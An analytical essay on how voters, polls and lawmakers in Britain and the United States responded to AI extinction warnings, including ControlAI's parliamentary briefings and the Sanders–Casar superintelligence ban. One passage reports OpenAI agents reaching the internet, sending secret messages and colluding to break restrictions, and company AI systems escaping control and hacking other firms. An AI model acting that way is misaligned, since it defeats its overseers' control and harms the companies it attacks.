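The comparison somewhat exaggerates the response to the suicide stories. Google Trends gives relative figures, so a huge spike in one term pushes the others towards zero on a shared graph. People searching for "AI suicide" may have wanted news of a particular family, while people worried about extinction might search for "superintelligence" or "will AI kill us". Searches for "AI regulation" could have risen because journalists covering Raine's death discussed regulation. The researchers call the data illustrative and say that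 membership and donation records would be better evidence.

Their data also stop a year before Coxon resigned. Given the 2023 peak, one would expect a burst of searches in September 2026, and it would be useful to know how quickly it faded. If it lasted only a week, the warning caught people's attention without building a movement.

### Votes in November 2026

The American midterm elections on 3 November let people act on their views about AI with almost no extra effort. The clearest results were on data centres, where voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). But people may vote against a data centre simply because of noise, water or electricity bills.

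Candidates' results are harder to interpret. Gage reports that super PACs (groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) focused on AI had spent $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million of this. Much of their money came from the AI industry, including $40 million that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit Public First Action. These donations don't show how many ordinary people fear extinction, and the groups that favour regulation wanted binding rules, not a halt to AI development.

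All 11 targets of two groups more hostile to the industry lost, but that figure counts Husted of Ohio twice, and most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The network around Public First offers a better comparison because it backed candidates from both parties. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, so party seems to have mattered far more than a candidate's position on AI.

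In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is not directly comparable with The Argument's finding that 6% put AI among their top two issues, because the exit poll combined AI with data centres and did not limit voters to two issues. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, point out that more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and other matters. Their caution is more credible because their employer, the Center for AI Safety, has good reason to claim a victory for its cause.

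Journalists disagree about how much AI influenced the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win, while *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both could be right, since an issue can add to a party's appeal without changing many votes by itself. The winners talked mostly about local concerns. In one of the speeches collected in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026), Sherrod Brown of Ohio told supporters, "I do not work for data centers."

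None of these contests offered voters a choice between halting AI development and continuing it. The results show that people will vote against AI companies' buildings, but not whether they would vote to ban superintelligence.

### Expecting it to happen anyway

Many people who want a halt do not expect one. In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette surveyed American adults for the Future of Life Institute and found that 67% thought superhuman AI would be developed, while only 23% thought something would prevent it. The survey report calls this "perceived inevitability", which sounds like fatalism.

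But just under two-thirds of the same people supported an immediate pause, so around three in ten must have both expected superhuman AI and wanted a pause. Differences between groups also count against fatalism. Only 14% of people aged 55 and over expected anything to prevent superhuman AI, compared with 28% of younger adults. Yet older people were overrepresented among those who wanted nobody to build it at all, or nobody to build it until it was confirmed safe. People who scored high on the survey's quiz about AI were also more likely than low scorers to expect superhuman AI (77% against 54%) and to want strong regulation.

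People can expect a threat and still take precautions against it, and the survey did not measure whether respondents thought precautions would help. Its question was also about whether superhuman AI would arrive, not whether it would kill everyone, so some respondents who expected it may have been looking forward to it.

Doubts about government bear more directly on perceived efficacy. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 American adults in May whether government policy would make sure that people use AI appropriately. Forty-seven percent said it probably would not, and 20% said it certainly would not. Someone who feels this way may see little point in writing to a legislator.

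Again, this is different from fatalism about extinction. "Appropriate ways" could refer to homework or hiring, and CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) notes that the doubters were especially likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Eighty percent of Democrats thought the government would fail, compared with 47% of Republicans, whose party held the White House. Much of the pessimism was therefore probably about a particular government, which voters can replace. Only the 20% who chose "certainly will not" sound resigned, and even they may believe that protests or a different Congress could change things.

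Trippenbach and colleagues found a more general sense of powerlessness in five countries, where respondents saw AI as something that happens to them. This could make people give up, but the researchers think it could also feed a grievance that campaigners can use. People who feel powerless may still act if they are resentful.

Major life choices would be stronger evidence than survey answers, because people have to give something up to make them. But the same belief can lead to very different choices. Expecting disaster, Coxon quit his job to warn people, while the people François Chollet heard from stopped saving for retirement. To find out which reaction is more common, researchers would have to start with everyone who expects extinction, not just those who write to a well-known scientist or join a campaign. They would also need to know who was anxious or depressed beforehand, since a person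 in despair may find a prediction of doom easier to believe.

### Why someone might expect extinction and do nothing

Suppose a woman tells a pollster that AI will probably wipe out humanity, and then does nothing about it. She may be a fatalist who thinks companies and governments will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. She may not really believe her answer, and may have picked "likely" because it seemed a sensible thing to say about a technology she distrusts. Or she may believe it and think a halt would work, but not know what one person could do to help.

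These three explanations call for different campaigns, but most existing data cannot distinguish them. For example, AI ranked barely higher among voters who called extinction likely than among other voters, which is consistent with all three. Asking people more detailed questions and, above all, giving them a chance to act would help to distinguish the explanations.

| Explanation | How she would answer further questions | What would get her to act |
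|---|---|---|
| Fatalism | Extinction is likely, and campaigns will not change that | Evidence that a halt is achievable, such as treaties that rivals have kept |
| Disbelief beneath the answer | Her estimate drops when the question gives a date, or changes a month later | Evidence that the danger is real |
| No visible way to help | Extinction is likely without a halt and unlikely with one, but she cannot name anything to do | A specific task that she can finish today |

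Spending and saving would provide a further check. A fatalist and someone who sees no way to help both have a reason to save less for old age, whereas someone who does not really believe in extinction would carry on as before. With people's permission, researchers could compare their survey answers with their pension contributions, rather than rely on their own accounts of their behaviour.

The limited evidence suggests to me that fatalism explains less of the inaction than the other two explanations do. Many Americans who expect superhuman AI still support a pause, and thousands of Britons who had done nothing for PauseAI signed up within days once the subject was in the news. People who had given up would not have bothered. The petition experiments also suggest this, since a seven-minute conversation was enough to get many sympathetic people to sign. But the control group could sign too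 and often did not, so some people need encouragement as well as an available task.

To test this directly, researchers could ask a representative sample the questions in the table, then randomly divide those who expect extinction into four groups. One group would read about treaties that rival powers have kept, another would read evidence of the danger, and a third would get a letter to their legislator that needed only a signature. The fourth would get none of these. Everyone would receive their legislator's address, and the researchers would count the letters sent. PauseAI could run a cheaper version now on its own mailing list, but the people on that list have already signed up, so very few of them would be fatalists.

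## How policymakers have responded

Only governments can impose a halt to AI development, so campaigners have to persuade policymakers as well as voters. Besides judging whether the warning is true, politicians have to consider that party colleagues notice what they sign, lobbyists argue the other side, and journalists may demand an explanation.

### Changing experts' minds

People who work on policy seem only slightly harder to persuade than everyone else. Cummings, in *You might not think so, but reading op-eds can change your mind*, describes an experiment by the political scientist Alexander Coppock and two researchers from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They randomly assigned 3,567 members of the public to read either no op-ed or one of five that argued for libertarian policies, such as a flat income tax. They then repeated the experiment with 2,169 "elites", including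 journalists, law professors, bankers and congressional staff.

About half of the people who read nothing agreed with a piece's position, compared with 65–70% of those who had just read it. Ten days later the gap had roughly halved, to between 7 and 10 points, and it changed little over the next 20 days. The elites changed their views slightly less than the public did.

None of the five pieces was about AI, and a flat tax is a far more familiar idea than human extinction. No opponent replied to the pieces, and in AI Impacts' polls a reply seemed to cancel a warning's effect. Cato affiliates or Senator Rand Paul wrote all of the pieces, so the two Cato researchers were testing their own side's arguments. The results give some reason to think that a written argument can change a congressional aide's opinion, but aides do not vote on bills, and the members of Congress they work for also have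 to think about re-election.

### Briefing lawmakers in person

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, has published unusually detailed accounts of its meetings with politicians. Leticia García Martínez, who leads its work with British parliamentarians, gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended all but 14, which were for their staff only.

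She asked them to support a short statement. It opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. It then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI, but it does not ask for a halt. Its extinction-risk message is cautious, since a signatory need only accept that eminent people have given the warning.

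*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met had signed the statement. The staffers and MPs who first saw it had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The number of signatories passed 100 by February 2026 (García Martínez, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*) and reached 125 on 5 May, about 9% of all parliamentarians in Westminster and the devolved legislatures (lgonza, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*).

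The names of experts helped a great deal in persuading parliamentarians. García Martínez found that if she simply said AI poses an extinction risk, the listener would ask "How so?" and she would have to prove it. So she handed parliamentarians the list of people who had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Some remarked as they read it, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She also brought newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep, and polls, including one in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

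Appeals to authority did badly in AI Impacts' polls and with Engagious's conservative focus groups. Politicians may respond better because they have to justify their signatures to other people and can easily cite a list of Nobel laureates.

Some parliamentarians suspected that company heads were exaggerating to attract investment. García Martínez answered that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and some employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same. A staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any unacceptably dangerous project.

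Others accepted the danger but doubted that anyone could deal with it. One argument was that governments had no hope of managing something this powerful if they could not even get videos of suicides off the internet. Another parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now introduces next steps earlier in the conversation. Research on fear appeals would support this approach, which is easier with legislators than with ordinary citizens because legislators can question ministers, propose amendments and recruit colleagues.

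### What the signatures show

The parliamentarians who signed were not a random sample. Many had first agreed to a meeting, and early on García Martínez looked for members with an interest in AI. She also warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that her ideas are stupid, so she counts signatures instead of compliments. Nobody offered similar lawmakers a version without the word "extinction", so the word may have increased or reduced the number of signatures ControlAI collected.

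The briefings account for only some of the signatures. lgonza estimates that about 48.5% of politicians who had not signed before their meeting went on to sign. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, well short of 125. Others signed without a meeting, including an estimated five to ten who responded to emails from constituents. Recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, who began introducing their colleagues, so later signatures partly reflect those supporters' influence. García Martínez also credits events outside the campaign, especially the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development.

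All these figures come from ControlAI or its allies. lgonza's article recommends giving ControlAI more money, and its authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found. The article compares the campaign with eight others in Britain, and the last column of the table is calculated from its figures for four of the campaigns.

| Campaign | What supporters backed | Lawmakers | Time | Lawmakers per month |
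|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| ControlAI | The statement on extinction risk and regulation | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | The Climate and Nature Bill | 246 | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |

ControlAI did well for a campaign that had about three people briefing politicians, few of whom knew the subject. When it began, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The Big Ask won support faster, but it had well over 100 staff, persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and asked those MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion.

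Unlike the Big Ask, which ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008, ControlAI's campaign has not produced a law. Its supporters have prompted two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not considered it by May. One of those MPs, Alex Sobel, also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and beyond. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

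Ministers, who set government policy, have mostly heard from industry and its supporters. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with these groups between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job, but they show that backbench signatures are still far from becoming government policy. Ministers can also accept the warning without calling for a halt. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided at all costs, but he did not propose one.

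Canada is a better test of how lawmakers respond to calls for a ban. More than 30 MPs and senators there have backed a statement asking their government to negotiate an international prohibition on superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. One ControlAI employee had met about 100 Canadian lawmakers, so asking for a prohibition evidently did not alienate every lawmaker. In the United States, by contrast, Soares found members of Congress who praised his book in private but would not endorse it in public.

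### Banning superintelligence in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, goes much further than the British statement. Besides its permanent ban and temporary pause, it would create a Department of AI to write the safety rules. It would also require the government to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence in other countries. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

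Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is broader than the usual meaning because it includes AI that only equals people.

The sponsors and their allies have given different reasons at different times.

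| Date | Proposal or statement | Dangers or warnings cited |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Report from Sanders's office | Loss of nearly 100 million American jobs |
| March 2026 | Moratorium on data centres, from Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Calls by researchers and company heads to pause or slow AI, among other concerns |
| June 2026 | Sanders's bill for a 50% public stake in the largest AI companies | Jobs, privacy and mental health |
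| 3 September 2026 | Announcement of the superintelligence ban | AI escaping control, hacking and new biological weapons |
| 23 September 2026 | Introduction of the ban | An "existential threat to humanity", a disaster like Chernobyl or a pandemic, harm to democracy and the financial system |
| 29 September 2026 | Representative Ro Khanna's plan for a temporary ban on self-improving AI | "Civilizational extinction risk" |
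| November 2026 | Casar's call for a narrower ban on self-improving AI | Too little control over AI that builds better AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Sanders's Senate speech | Human extinction, jobs, privacy, democracy and children's wellbeing |

In its first announcement of the ban, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said that AI could help create bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people, and that the future of humanity should not be in the hands of "Big Tech oligarchs". It did not use the word "extinction" or mention jobs. Stronger language came three weeks later from Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer and one of the AI company employees who endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes him as saying that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the current path. His statement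 is close to the extinction-by-default narrative, though it came from an endorser rather than a politician.

In his December speech, Sanders cited Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of human extinction (Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*). He did not say that extinction was likely, and he allowed that the experts' fears might all be wrong, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He was demanding something close to MIRI's policy based on a much weaker claim, which suggests that a politician can call for a ban without believing that everyone will die by default.

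Sanders declared AI a national emergency in the speech, but only the president can formally declare one. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), his bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September. He plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

Casar has meanwhile looked for a bill that would be easier to pass. In November he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. A day earlier, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that Casar called a "skinny bill" against self-improvement an important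 priority for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican votes.

Khanna had already proposed something similar, in blunter language than Sanders's. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). The most explicit mention of extinction therefore accompanied a narrower, temporary ban.

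### Did warnings of extinction lead to the bill?

Jacob Coxon resigned five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, so his resignation cannot have prompted it. At most, it affected how they argued for the bill afterwards.

Sanders had heard similar warnings well before that. In an earlier Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he wrote that Hinton had told him it was only a matter of time before AI became smarter than humans. He compared the danger to HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In a Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he said AI kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy "and maybe the human race". That article quotes a 55% figure from Quinnipiac's March poll, so it probably appeared before the September update.

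But these fears had not yet led Sanders to propose a ban. When he introduced his bill for a public stake in AI companies in June, his arguments were about jobs, privacy and mental health (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). A series of alarming incidents followed. In July the public learned that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their systems had escaped human control and hacked other companies.

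That summer Sanders wrote to the heads of the three companies asking them to pause, and warned that the Senate would act if they did not (Common Dreams). His September announcement said the bill addressed "these recent events" and held the companies to their past promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) also linked the proposal to a string of AI-powered cyberattacks.

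The incidents probably explain why the bill came in September, while the older warnings help explain why it bans superintelligence. A senator worried only about jobs and inequality could propose taxing the companies or taking a share of them, as Sanders had already done. A permanent ban on superintelligence makes more sense if he also feared AI that nobody could control. However, the Future of Life Institute's petition for a prohibition had been public since October 2025, so he may have taken the policy from campaigners without sharing all their reasons.

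Electoral motives are harder to separate from the rest. Anger about data centres was growing, and Sanders had been among the first in Congress to respond to it. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said when he introduced the bill (Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The poll showing 68% support for the bill came out after the announcement, so that result cannot have persuaded him, though he could still have expected the idea to be popular.

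### The case against a halt

President Trump mainly argues that AI is a race. At the United Nations in September 2026, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He added that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

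Trump and MIRI both think superintelligence would be immensely powerful, but they disagree about whether the country that builds it would control it. An American halt could give China a decisive advantage if the builder would have control, but otherwise no country would win by building it first. Telling Trump that superintelligence is even more powerful than he thinks could therefore make him more eager to build it first.

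MIRI, which campaigns for a halt, also agrees with him that stopping only American companies would not be enough. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill tells the government to seek an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on one. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that "we can do that again now". That treaty shows that rivals can agree to limits, but it limited weapons both governments already had, while an AI agreement would require each country to give up something it hopes to build first.

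Politicians who distrust AI companies have reached opposite conclusions about the warnings. The British parliamentarians who suspected hype were inclined to discount them, while Sanders thinks they call for action. Without relying on trust in the companies, he takes their leaders' admissions seriously and argues that if they say they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them carry on.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would punish people for what an AI system might do rather than for harm it has done. The bill prohibits developing, owning, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies are already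 developing. Reckless violations, as well as deliberate ones, could lead to prison sentences. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but those remarks do not address the objection about the most advanced models.

Many people who take the danger seriously reject a permanent ban. Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, urged Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal. Three weeks later, he praised Sanders and Casar for confronting superintelligence but called for "a more measured approach". Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the world may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and certainly needs an AI agency. He opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral.

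Senator Chris Van Hollen said Congress needed to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)). His position resembles that of the poll respondents who wanted companies to prove they could control superhuman AI before building it. The problem for MIRI is that politicians may decide the safeguards are good enough long before they are.

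### Whether demanding a ban helps milder rules

A movement's most radical members can help or hurt its moderates, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. Compulsory safety tests may look modest next to a permanent ban with 20-year prison sentences, and legislators who vote for the tests can present themselves as sensible. But opponents may use the ban to portray every safety rule as the first step towards shutting the industry down.

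Some events in the autumn of 2026 fit the hopeful version. Khanna announced his temporary ban six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their permanent one, and Casar moved on to a narrower proposal that he thought Republicans might support. Several possible presidential candidates published AI plans in September. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI.

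None of this shows that the ban made milder rules more attractive. All these politicians had just heard about the same hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation, and they faced the same elections. Some may have begun preparing their proposals before Sanders and Casar announced theirs. Khanna's bill is only mild by comparison, since it too would prohibit a kind of AI research and have people who continued it prosecuted.

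Marcus wanted the AI agency but opposed the bill that would create it, because the bill also contained the ban. His opposition illustrates one way a radical demand can reduce support for a more moderate one. If the two had been in separate bills, he could have supported the agency and opposed the ban. The episode is therefore evidence against combining the demands in one bill, but it isn't evidence against making both demands.

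Campaigners disagree over whether SB 1047 failed in California because it was too controversial or too timid. The British campaigns that lgonza compared are of limited help in settling this, because none was the radical wing of a larger movement. The Big Ask shows that legislators sometimes accept an unprecedented demand, since no country had passed a binding climate law when the campaign called for one. However, most of those legislators already believed in climate change.

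ControlAI first asked parliamentarians to support binding regulation, then discussed a prohibition with them as they came to understand the issue. This suggests that a group with a radical aim can recruit politicians through a moderate request, but it does not show how those politicians would vote on a ban. García Martínez advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential and compromise on the rest, so that they don't lose the whole policy over a minor detail. MIRI could compromise on penalties or on which agency enforces the law, but not on the halt itself.

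The new Congress may provide better evidence, because Sanders's ban and Casar's narrower bill could come before the same legislators. The radical demand will probably have helped if Republicans who reject the ban co-sponsor the narrower bill and say they prefer it as the reasonable alternative, and done harm if they cite the ban as a reason to oppose both. Either bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.
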